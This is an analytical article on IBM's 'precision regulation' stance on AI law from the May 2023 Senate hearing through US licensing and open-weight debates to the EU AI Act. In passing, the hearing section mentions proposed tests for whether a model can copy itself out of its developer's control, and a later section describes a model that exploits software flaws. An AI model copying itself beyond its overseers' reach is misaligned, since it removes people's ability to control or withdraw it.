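# IBM's "precision regulation" position on AI, from the May 2023 Senate hearing to 2026

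## What IBM asked Congress for in May and June 2023

Precision regulation is IBM's name for an approach to artificial intelligence in which the law sets rules for particular uses of AI, stricter where a use can do more harm, and leaves the technology itself unregulated. IBM has used the phrase since 2020. On 16 May 2023 Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, presented the idea to the US Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, at the first of a series of hearings on rules for AI. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT about half a year earlier, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI systems. Altman and Marcus both wanted a new agency and licences, while Montgomery wanted something narrower.

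IBM sells mainly to businesses. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) describes a company that helps its clients run supply chains, modernise electricity grids and protect financial networks from fraud, and that is not consumer-facing. A week before the hearing, IBM had announced watsonx, a platform of foundation models for business. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which came up throughout the hearing. The developer of an AI model or system builds it, and the deployer puts it to use with customers, workers or citizens. IBM is often the developer, and a client such as a bank is the deployer. IBM therefore has an interest in rules that fall on deployers, since they tend to reach its clients before they reach IBM, though the case for such rules may still be sound.

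Montgomery ran IBM's privacy programme and co-chaired its AI Ethics Board, an internal body that reviews uses of AI and was central to IBM's decision to drop general-purpose facial recognition. She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President, and on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce. She testified at the hearing on IBM's behalf.

### The 2020 paper

IBM first set out the idea in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran the company's new Policy Lab from Washington and Brussels. They started from the observation that AI turns up in too many industries for one set of rules to fit them all. A company's duties should grow with the risk of its system, and the risk depends on the intended use, on how much of the decision the machine takes, and on how heavily the person at the other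 end relies on it. From there they made five demands on companies:

1. Name a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal guidance and compliance.
2. Assess every system's potential for harm, and assess high-risk uses in depth, keeping records that an auditor can check.
3. Tell consumers and businesses what an AI system is for. Source code and trade secrets can stay private, and harmless applications may need less disclosure or none.
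4. Be able to explain how a system reached a conclusion that matters to somebody, which means keeping audit trails on input and training data.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security before sale or deployment, and again afterwards.

From here on, a "high-risk use" means one that can seriously affect a person's rights, safety, or access to credit, housing, work or services.

A company's obligations depend on whether it is a "provider", an "owner" or both. Providers contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, while owners train, manage, control or operate the models that go into commercial use. This resembles the split between developers and deployers, except that training is assigned to the owner. The split suited task-specific models, which were often trained by the firm that ran them, but it suits foundation models badly because one company trains the model and thousands of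 others use it. By 2023 IBM was writing about developers and deployers instead.

Hagemann and Leclerc asked for little new law. They wanted disclosure to be required, but thought governments could achieve their aims on bias testing without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements" if companies followed agreed definitions and standards. Public bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, would bring the parties together to write those standards, and firms that certified their own compliance might get some protection from liability. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) covered the proposals on 21 January 2020, under a headline that described IBM as pushing business to help government develop the rules.

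### The written testimony

Three years later, Montgomery asked for more mandatory regulation. Her written argument begins by comparing AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane. The rules for desks and aeroplanes depend on what those products are for, not on the wrench. She argued that Congress should likewise govern the deployment of AI "in specific use-cases, not regulating the technology itself". In the terms central to later disputes, she wanted use-based rules, which apply because of what a system does, such as deciding on credit or hiring. She opposed model-level rules, which apply because of properties of the model itself, such as its capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

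The proposal had four elements. First, the strictest rules should apply to the riskiest uses, so a system that supports decisions on housing or employment would face stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Second, the law should clearly define which uses are high-risk, based on how large and how likely the possible harm is. Third, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Fourth, companies should show the impact of their high-risk systems.

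On three points Montgomery wanted the law to oblige companies to act:

- Companies "should be required to conduct impact assessments" for higher-risk uses, and to attest that they have done so. An impact assessment is a documented test of how a system performs and whom it might harm, including tests for bias.
- Congress should write disclosure to users into law for certain uses of AI.
- Developers should have to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on.

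Montgomery did not tie the last of these, the disclosure requirement, to any particular use, so a developer would have to make the disclosure whether its model ended up drafting emails or screening tenants. This is a light model-level rule in a proposal that otherwise rejects such rules. Montgomery was less definite about internal governance. She wrote that companies "must have (or be required to have)" an ethics official and an ethics board, which leaves open whether Congress should act.

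Montgomery also opposed a pause in AI training. An open letter that spring, signed by Marcus and some 27,000 others, had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Montgomery said this was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today", but she offered no evidence for that claim.

### The exchanges in the hearing room

Montgomery's spoken answers, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), were looser than her written text. Her position also changed over the course of the hearing.

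Richard Durbin, the committee's chair, asked why a company like IBM was seeking regulation. Montgomery said that trust was IBM's licence to operate, and that the law should regulate AI "at the point of risk", where technology meets society.

Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, had just got Altman and Marcus to agree to an agency that would license AI tools. Under such a regime, a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain models and can lose that permission. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and would rather build on existing regulators. She noted that no agency regulated the technology, and Graham asked whether one should. "I don't think so," she said, and began to explain, but he interrupted to say that IBM saw no need for an agency. He then asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools. "Some of them,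 potentially, yes," said Montgomery, and she returned to the need to define risks.

That second answer is hard to reconcile with the written testimony. The two could be consistent, since a use-based system could well require a licence for, say, a tool that diagnoses patients. But Graham had asked about producing the tool, and he moved on before Montgomery could say which tools she had in mind. IBM did not flatly reject licensing until September 2023.

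Montgomery told Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, that the EU's AI Act was conceived along the same lines as precision regulation. She resisted creating an agency because, she said, Congress should not slow down action on "real risks right now" when existing regulators had already declared that they could act in their own fields. Coons objected that those regulators were short of money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed, answering "Absolutely" and then "Correct". Her position therefore makes sense only if Congress also strengthens those regulators, which neither her opening statement nor her written testimony had asked it to do.

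John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, followed by monitoring by an agency that could recall products, and money for safety research. Kennedy had to interrupt Montgomery several times before she listed transparency about data and performance, a definition of the highest-risk uses, and impact assessments.

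Altman later told another senator that licensing could apply above a threshold of computing power, which would be easiest to write, or of capability, which would be more accurate. The capabilities he suggested were manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to leave room below the threshold for start-ups, researchers and open-source models. Most models called open-source are more precisely open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, or weights, and run or modify them. IBM would soon defend these models in the dispute over licensing.

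Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, then said that cars have several federal agencies dedicated to them, and asked Montgomery whether she could imagine a need for a similar, nimble agency to monitor AI. She replied, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, she said Congress should make sure it had "the skills and resources in place" to regulate uses of the technology and to understand emerging risks, and added, "So, yes."

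Montgomery conceded less than her first "absolutely" suggests. Booker had asked what she could imagine, and her second answer was mostly about expertise and resources, which either existing regulators or a new one could have. Peter Welch of Vermont, who had sat through the whole session, spoke next and still counted two of the three witnesses in favour of an agency. Nobody seems to have taken her answers as a change of position, but they were given under oath and were plainly softer than what she had told Graham.

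She kept closer to her written text on the question of a pause in AI development. When Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked for her view, she said the time should go to ethics and responsible technology "as opposed to pausing development". Hawley suggested that a pause might help with that. She replied that she was "not sure how practical it is to pause", but that safety protocols should be a priority.

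### One tool, many uses

The best objection to IBM's approach came from Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii. Hirono said a person can ask the same AI system for a funny joke or for something that amounts to election fraud. She did not see how a law based on use would distinguish the two, and she thought the country would need "a heck of a lot more" than a focus on use. The chair then called the next senator, and Montgomery never replied.

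Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had already told the committee about asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, with advice on where to go instead. ChatGPT, which nobody had deployed as an election tool, wrote a tweet telling voters to go to an invented address on Elm Street.

Montgomery's testimony cited *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, an IBM white paper she had written with two colleagues, Francesca Rossi and Joshua New. The three summarized it in IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*. They acknowledged that foundation models bring new risks and increase existing ones, and they named hallucination, the generation of false but plausible content. They still argued that the best protection was a risk-based framework "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". They wanted policymakers to promote transparency,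 keep their methods flexible, distinguish between kinds of business model and study emerging risks. Montgomery testified that risk-based rules cover every application, including unforeseen ones, whereas regulating AI "in a vacuum" would be a serious error.

If a bank builds a loan-screening tool on a foundation model, IBM's approach treats the bank as the deployer and lending as a high-risk use, so the bank owes an impact assessment regardless of what else the model is used for. The approach handles this case well, and arguably better than a model-level rule could, because whoever writes a rule for the model cannot know which of its many applications will be used to assess borrowers.

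The Bloomington tweet is different because the deployer is OpenAI and the use is whatever the next visitor types. A regulator could class general-purpose chatbots as high-risk, but that would in effect be a rule about what the model is able to do. If the regulator classed them as low-risk, no one would owe an impact assessment. The law can still punish a person who spreads a false polling address, though probably after the polls have closed. Montgomery had told Coons that any algorithm "used in that context", meaning elections, should come with disclosure of its data and performance, but someone using a chatbot to mislead voters will not disclose either. The wrench comparison fails for the same reason, since inspectors can find the few aircraft manufacturers but cannot easily find everyone who might misuse a chatbot.

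Technical disclosure by developers is the part of IBM's proposal that helps most here, and also the part that fits the proposal least, because it applies to a general-purpose model however the model is used. Deployers need this disclosure too. A bank, for example, can't document training data that its supplier keeps secret. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) graded developers on how much they reveal about their models and found most of them opaque. It warned that if new laws put information duties mainly on deployers, the deployers could face legal exposure for models they can't inspect.

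*Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) addresses Hirono's problem and recommends management-based regulation. Regulators would press developers and users to manage their own risks proactively, and would need ample resources and excellent staff to monitor them. Montgomery's ethics officials and ethics boards fit this approach, but she had left open whether the law should require them. Such a regulator is close to what Booker was asking her about.

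IBM's answer meets Hirono's objection when a business uses AI for a known purpose, which is the kind of AI IBM sells, but not when a chatbot is open to everybody. IBM has no consumer platform, as Montgomery told the senators more than once.

### The written answers of 5 June

In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) answered follow-up questions from Senators Durbin and Blumenthal on 5 June, after the hearing. One answer lists seven things that IBM supports. Four are familiar: different rules for different risks, guidance on which uses are high-risk, disclosure for consumer-facing uses, and impact assessments. The fifth is a mechanism for identifying harms that existing regulators lack the authority to remedy, which partly addresses Coons's complaint.

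The last two requests were new. One was federal preemption, where federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Montgomery had not raised it in her testimony or at the hearing. The wording is "federal preemption of state laws addressing similar concerns", which most naturally means that state laws would give way once Congress had passed its own rules on the subject. Nothing in it suggests that states should refrain from regulating while Congress does nothing.

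The other was enforcement by agencies with technical expertise, "rather than through a private right of action". A private right of action lets individuals sue under a statute themselves, in place of or alongside an agency. This position is hard to reconcile with Montgomery's answer at the end of the hearing. Hawley had proposed such a right for people harmed by AI and asked how IBM would like a suit for $100 billion. When Montgomery began to respond, Blumenthal, who was chairing, interrupted to say that she had suggested a duty of care, "which I think fits the idea of a private right ..." She answered, "Yes, that's exactly right."

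Montgomery's "yes" could cover both parts of Blumenthal's sentence or only the first, that she had suggested a duty of care. The earlier exchanges favour the narrower reading. When she had spoken of reasonable care, she was discussing Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. IBM wanted platforms to have that protection only if they took reasonable care. Straight after her "yes", she turned to existing law, saying that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring because it relied on an AI tool is "responsible for that today". She did not ask for a new right to sue in any of these remarks. Still, a senator could easily have thought she was agreeing with Hawley, and IBM's position became clear only with the letter of 5 June.

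In the same letter, Montgomery also told Durbin that AI needed no new liability framework, because the common law would work through most of the questions, and that Section 230's protections should not extend to AI. IBM accepted that people would continue to sue under existing law but opposed a new statute that would give them further grounds.

The list of 5 June omits technical disclosure by developers and internal governance, both of which IBM had proposed in May. In another answer, Montgomery wrote that rules should target the entities "actually deploying AI systems that interact with individuals". The omissions are weak evidence of a retreat, since a list of seven short items may be incomplete. But developer disclosure was the one duty that would have applied to IBM as a maker of models, regardless of how its clients used them.

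These are the commitments against which IBM's later statements can be checked:

- Rules attach to uses of AI, and the strictest go to high-risk uses.
- Existing regulators do the work, and no new agency regulates the technology. Montgomery's "yes" to Booker is the exception.
- There is no general licensing of AI models. In 2023 this followed from the first commitment more than from anything Montgomery said, since she allowed that some tools might need a licence.
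- The law requires impact assessments for high-risk uses, and disclosure to people who are dealing with an AI system.
- Federal rules displace state laws on similar concerns, and agencies enforce them without a private right of action.

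## Licensing and open models, from September 2023

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gathered technology executives in Washington to advise senators on AI. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates came, and so did Arvind Krishna, IBM's chairman and chief executive. That month Krishna boiled precision regulation down to three principles:

- "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms."
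- "Make AI creators and deployers accountable, not immune to liability."
- "Support open AI innovation, not an AI licensing regime."

In May, Montgomery had told the Senate that some AI tools might need a licence. Krishna, however, wrote that a licensing regime would be "a serious blow to open innovation". He made no exception for dangerous uses such as diagnosing patients, though requiring a permit for one such use might still be compatible with his view. IBM has kept to this position. In May 2024, Krishna compared regulating AI technology to regulating dial-up modems in 1995, in Yahoo Finance's *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*. In April 2025, an IBM official repeated all three principles in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune (2025).

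Krishna went further on liability than Montgomery had in June, when she wanted rules aimed at the companies that deploy AI. He also wanted AI's creators to be liable for harm, such as a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud. In the October 2023 interview *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, he joked that this view does not make him very popular. He also acknowledged that IBM's own legal risk would be limited, partly because it mostly builds models for other companies.

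Krishna cited semiconductors as a precedent. "We have never licensed the invention of new chips," he wrote, because governments regulate when, where and how people use them. Medicines are a precedent for licensing. Regulators must approve a new drug for a stated use before anyone may sell it, so a system can regulate by use and still require licences. IBM's support for regulating uses therefore doesn't by itself justify opposing licences.

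### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when the companies under a regulator's supervision come to steer it for their own benefit. Krishna packed his argument into a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Getting and keeping a licence costs money and time, and much of that cost is the same for a large applicant as for a small one.
2. The cost therefore weighs most on small companies and on open-source developers, who may earn nothing directly from a model they give away.
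3. Some of them give up or never start.
4. The companies already in the lead face less competition, and their market power hardens.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Step 2 depends on how Congress designs the licence. Under the threshold Altman had proposed, a start-up with a small model would pay nothing, and OpenAI, Google and a few rivals would bear the cost. Krishna did not address this version of licensing. He could have answered that a fixed computing threshold covers more developers every year as computing gets cheaper, and that the largest companies would then lobby over whether to raise it.

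For large open-weight models, though, there is a stronger argument for his conclusion than cost. If an agency revoked a licence, OpenAI could switch the model off, but Meta could not do the same with its Llama models, because it publishes the weights and other people have copies on their own machines. An agency that wanted revocation to work could hardly license a powerful open-weight model in the first place, however much its developer was willing to spend.

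Brookings (2024) agreed with IBM that licensing would be impractical and anti-competitive, but called for a dedicated regulator to write and enforce AI standards. These positions are consistent, because the regulatory capture argument is a reason to oppose licences but gives little support to IBM's other claim, that the United States needs no new AI agency.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot withdraw it or cut off a user, as the developer of a closed model can. This makes open models very hard to license, but it is also the best reason for some control before release. If somebody downloads a model to write malicious software, rules on use can be applied to them only after the harm, if at all, as with the false polling address in Bloomington.

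In July 2026 IBM signed Nvidia's joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it still opposes a prohibition.

IBM defends open models partly by arguing that nobody has shown they are dangerous. Its *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), submitted to the White House on 28 February 2025, said there was no robust scientific evidence for the risks of open weights, so it was too early to draw conclusions about managing them. It cited work by the research organisation RAND, which it read as showing that leading models gave would-be biological attackers nothing they could not find with a web search. RAND published that work in March 2024, and it applies to the models of that time. By April 2026,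 Rob Thomas, who heads IBM's software business, was writing about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws at a level few human experts can match. His *Open Source, After Mythos* (2026) called the risks real. Mythos does not refute RAND's work, because hacking and biological attacks are different dangers, but it makes IBM's appeal to missing evidence less convincing. That appeal also suits closed models better than open ones, because a company can withdraw a closed model if evidence of danger emerges after release, whereas for an open model the evidence helps only with the next one.

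The other part of the answer is that openness improves security. Thomas argued that scrutiny usually protects systems better than concealment does. The signatories of July 2026 added that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also said that outsiders may never notice when a closed model fails. This argument has some merit. Anthropic gave Mythos first to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and a hospital outside such a programme has to protect itself with whatever tools it can get.

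The comparison with open-source software, on which IBM relies heavily, is loose. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, noted that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways. A programmer can find a faulty line in source code and publish a correction, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and an attacker has no reason to install the corrected version. IBM's own example of safety research with open weights is "self-destructing models", a technique that reduces the risk of bad actors exploiting a dual-use model. A developer would have to build this safeguard into the model itself before release.

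IBM's answer is convincing against a general ban on open weights but much weaker against a requirement to test only the most capable models before release. IBM left some room for such a requirement in 2025, when it wrote that "novel regulatory approaches may be warranted at some point" for foundation models, though it wanted no untested solutions in the meantime.

### The AI Alliance, the NTIA and California

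IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, presented it as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. The alliance listed AMD, Intel, Oracle, Hugging Face and Stability AI among its partners and collaborators, along with universities and public bodies such as CERN and NASA. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* noted that the largest cloud companies and Nvidia were missing.

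The Alliance's founding document used IBM's term in one of the group's aims, which was to inform policymakers about the "benefits, risks, solutions and precision regulation for AI". Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, wrote in Fortune (2023) that the group would argue for open innovation to regulators. On the same day IBM published *Why We Must Protect an Open Innovation Ecosystem for AI*, in which Joshua New of its Policy Lab rejected both licensing and "regulating technology rather than its application". New was writing only for IBM. The Alliance's list of aims contains no position on licences, so NASA did not endorse IBM's position by joining.

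IBM and the Alliance also submitted separate comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecommunications agency. President Biden's executive order on AI had called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights, and the NTIA received 362 comments by the deadline of 27 March 2024. According to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, IBM urged the agency to preserve the benefits of open innovation for safety, competitiveness and transparency. The Alliance wanted research into marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds to what people can already do without it, and risk management frameworks for developing open models. The request for frameworks goes further than IBM's emphasis on uses because it concerns how developers build the models. Databricks, a data company, was closer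 to IBM's original position. It wanted the obligations placed on deployers, and open weights allowed even for the most advanced models.

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, and IBM and the AI Alliance were both pleased with it. In 2025 IBM quoted the agency as concluding that "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights". In the passage that the Alliance reproduced, the NTIA said that the government should not do so "at this time", and advised it to monitor the risks, collect evidence and keep the capacity to respond quickly. IBM left out both the qualifier and the monitoring. The omission matters because monitoring is the NTIA's answer to the problem that weights cannot be recalled once released, and it would require somebody in government to watch the models themselves.

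In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a model-level rule covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. The bill would have required their developers to adopt safety protocols and keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, but it did not create a licence. IBM's principles clearly count against such a bill, because its duties depended on a model's size rather than its use, but this is an inference from the principles, not a statement IBM made about the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, another model-level rule, which puts transparency duties on developers of models above a computing threshold. Between the two, a state working group on frontier models produced a draft report. In its feedback on the draft, the AI Alliance recommended the NTIA's findings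 and a Federal Trade Commission statement that open-weight models could drive innovation and reduce costs. The Alliance's recommendations do not bind IBM, and its 2025 comment to the White House included a note that the content did not reflect the views of any particular member.

### Weights, chips and exports

Montgomery signed IBM's February 2025 submission, which asked the Trump administration to regulate uses of AI by risk, whether the underlying model is open or closed. IBM wrote that policymakers should avoid "putting a thumb on the scale against open". However, it wanted government support to favor open models. Its first priority was to speed up the adoption of American open-source AI, with publicly supported computing and data that smaller developers could share.

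The same rule can also affect open and closed developers differently. If every developer had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, only open developers would be unable to comply, because they can't recall weights they have released. A rule covering only deployers would treat both kinds of developer alike, but it would not account for this difference.

IBM wrote that future export controls should cover hardware, "not AI model weights or software". It argued that the United States gains more influence as more foreign developers build on American open models. An export control on open weights would also, in practice, forbid their publication, because anyone in the world can download them.

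For hardware, IBM suggested limiting how many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) a target country could operate in parallel in one data centre or region. It also asked the Commerce Department to loosen the handling of small sales by clarifying an exception for low-performance shipments in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, so that exporters could use distributors if they knew the chips' final recipient.

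The proposal fits the literal wording of what Krishna wrote in 2023, since an export limit governs where people use chips and not their invention. But it fits the principle behind his words badly, because a cap on processors applies equally whether a data centre is reading hospital scans or designing missiles. It limits computing power, much like Altman's threshold for licences, but applies to the chips instead of the model.

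IBM could defend the cap on practical grounds. Chips are physical objects that few companies make and customs officers can count, while weights cost nothing to copy. American rules on how AI is used also do not reach a foreign military, so no better-targeted rule is available. Both points are fair, but the second applies equally to a foreign hacker who downloads an American open-weight model, and IBM wants no control in that case.

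### IBM's commercial interest

The obvious explanation for IBM's position is that open models are good for its business. Thomas comes close to saying this when he writes that open systems do not destroy value but move it "up the stack", towards implementation, reliability, orchestration, trust and knowledge of the client's field. This is roughly what IBM sells. Its subsidiary Red Hat makes its money by supporting open-source software for companies, and in 2026 IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion to open source, with more than 20,000 engineers working on its security and maintenance. Cheaper models leave clients with more of their budget to spend on everything around the model. By early 2026, IBM's AI business was bringing in more than $4 billion a year in recurring revenue, Millward (2026) reported in *In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'*.

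Researchers were suspicious of such arguments early on. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, quoted researchers who wrote that companies use openness as a "rhetorical wand" to entrench their positions, and who advised considering each company's interests when reading its advocacy.

IBM made its own Granite models generally available on 28 September 2023, according to its press releases, about two weeks after Schumer's forum. Those models were proprietary, and IBM began to publish Granite weights under an open licence only in 2024. Krishna was therefore defending open developers before IBM was much of one itself, which weakens the explanation that he did so to benefit Granite. But IBM was already selling a platform on which clients could run other companies' open models, so its wider business could still explain his position. IBM's embrace of Linux in the 2000s is ambiguous evidence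 too, since it shows a long attachment to open source that has also been a long-running commercial strategy.

IBM's commercial interest explains why it argues so hard for open models, but does not make the argument wrong. Two non-profits took a similar position in their comments to the NTIA. The research group EleutherAI warned that restricting open weights would have serious drawbacks and little benefit, and the Wikimedia Foundation preferred supporting open technology to relying on closed systems.

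### Open weights in 2026

IBM signed a joint letter on 24 July 2026, while Washington was discussing a possible ban on Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X to argue against a ban (Fortune, 2026). The original version had 25 signatories, including IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI, and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. In 2023, by contrast, IBM had built its alliance without the big cloud companies, and OpenAI's chief executive had been calling for AI licensing.

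The signatories asked for wider access to computing, shared training data and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models", a phrase that does not specify when restrictions would be timely. They also defended distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, and wanted targeted legal remedies where companies do it unlawfully.

Speaking for IBM alone, Thomas had gone further in April, writing, "The more critical the technology, the stronger the case for openness." This is in tension with precision regulation, under which rules get stricter as the stakes rise. The two positions are compatible if the model is open and the strict rules apply to whoever deploys it. They conflict when the danger comes from what the model can do regardless of who uses it, as with the hacking ability that prompted Thomas to write.

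In November Krishna forecast that open-weight models would process 80% of all tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, within three to five years, and probably nearer three. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026) took the figure from an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV and stressed that it measures usage, not revenue. In October, *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %* reported Krishna's estimate that open-weight models cost 10% to 25% as much per token as the leading models. If that ratio held, 80% of the tokens would bring in only about 29% to 50% of the spending, and proprietary companies would keep the rest.

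IBM profits from what Krishna predicts will succeed, which is a reason for some caution about his number. He also estimated that China was about six months ahead in open-weight models, which undercuts IBM's 2025 hope that the world would build on American ones. A Chinese lead strengthens IBM's argument against restricting American weights, because developers abroad could switch to Chinese models. It also means that much of the world's AI could soon run on models that no one can withdraw, from developers outside the reach of American law. Regulation would then have to rely almost entirely on rules about how AI is used.

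## IBM and the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

When Senator Coons asked in May 2023 whether the European Union was heading in the right direction, Montgomery replied that the "conception" of its AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and its draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for:

- The Act bans a short list of uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.
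- It allows high-risk uses under conditions. These include hiring, credit, education and policing, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, a company must manage its risks, check its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible.
- Some systems carry only a duty of disclosure. People must know, for instance, when they are talking to a chatbot.

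Most other software, such as a spam filter, gets no new duties.

The Act's high-risk and disclosure tiers are close to what Montgomery asked of Congress. Her four elements included no bans, but when Senator Kennedy pressed her for examples, she said the Act outlaws some uses as "just simply too dangerous", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Kennedy asked whether Congress should pass a law like that, and she answered only that it needed to define the highest-risk uses.

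She and the Commission differed more over who should comply. IBM wanted rules focused on deployers, but the Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", the company that develops it and markets it under its own name. The distinction makes little difference if a bank builds its own loan-screening tool with IBM's software, because the bank is both provider and deployer. But if IBM sells a finished hiring tool, the main duties fall on IBM.

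### IBM's requests in Brussels

IBM (2021) had dealt with this problem in its submission to the Commission on the draft Act. The company welcomed the risk-based approach, supported all the proposed bans and agreed that people have a right to know when they are dealing with AI. One of its main concerns was the boundary between a tool and an AI system. IBM gave the example of Watson Studio, a workspace in which clients build their own AI. It argued that the definition of an AI system should exclude such a tool because it has no purpose until a client gives it one.

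IBM also proposed a new clause under which suppliers of software, components and "pre-trained models" would not count as providers. A company that trained a model and supplied it to others would therefore have had no obligations as a provider, however capable the model was. After ChatGPT's release, the clause would have exempted the companies that many legislators most wanted to regulate, though in 2021 it probably looked like a technical clarification.

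Several of IBM's other requests did better. The table compares them with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| IBM's request in 2021 | The Act in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of pre-trained models are not providers | Developers of general-purpose models have duties of their own |
| Whoever turns a tool into a high-risk system becomes its provider | Largely the same |
| Not every human-resources application is high-risk | Most hiring and staff-management uses are on the list, with an exception for minor tasks that pose no significant risk |
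| Drop the demand that data be "free of errors" | Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| Authorities get no access to source code | Authorities can get access, under conditions |
| More than 24 months before the rules apply | 24 months for most high-risk uses |

The request on human resources is in some tension with Montgomery's testimony, which gave employment as one of two examples of uses that deserve stricter rules. The two positions are compatible, though, because she was talking about systems that support decisions on people's jobs, while IBM's complaint in 2021 was that the draft treated every human resources application alike.

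### How rules for models entered the Act

"Conception" was the right word, because the draft had changed by the time of the hearing. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, had proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, with the Commission to settle the details later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributed this postponement to a campaign by "Big Tech" to shift responsibility onto "downstream deployers". The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, was describing the industry as a whole, but IBM's 2021 clause would have had the same effect.

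Parliament went further five days before Montgomery testified, when two of its committees backed duties for all providers of foundation models. The full Parliament followed in June 2023. These duties applied regardless of a model's risk category, as the law firm Taylor Wessing noted in *AI Act at risk* (2023), so they were model-level rules. In November, France and Germany tried to replace them with self-regulation, as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* recounts. The attempt failed, and on 8 December the negotiators settled on two tiers of binding duties.

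IBM's public statements during these months continued to support the original design. On 3 June, SwissCognitive's *AI is getting smarter with foundation models* (2023) carried an article from IBM Research that called for worldwide "precise regulations" like those in the Commission's draft. In its white paper on foundation models, IBM also said that rules should stay "technology neutral".

It is unclear how hard IBM pushed privately against the model rules, but trade associations opposed them openly. A group of them complained about unclear definitions and scope in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023). When the deal was reached, the director general of the trade group DIGITALEUROPE said in its statement *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that the group had supported rules on the uses of AI, "not the technology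 itself", and that the late addition of foundation models had "turned this on its head". IBM did not issue the statement, but it uses almost the same words as IBM's own principle.

On 13 March 2024, the day Parliament adopted the Act, IBM (2024) praised it as a "much-needed framework" that would foster trust while "promoting innovation and competitiveness". Montgomery called it "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and singled out its risk-based approach. But the Act also included a threshold of computing power, the kind of rule she had advised Congress against.

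One explanation is that IBM judged the law as a whole, and most of it follows the use-based design. IBM also stood to gain because it sells watsonx.governance, a toolkit that helps companies monitor their AI systems and comply with AI rules. By the end of May it had published a post on the compliance steps companies needed to know. Another reason is that the model rules require little of IBM.

### What the model rules require of IBM

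As the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) sums it up, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give the companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
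4. Publish a summary of the content used in training.

The first two obligations do not apply to a model released under a free and open licence with its weights, architecture and instructions for use made public. This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

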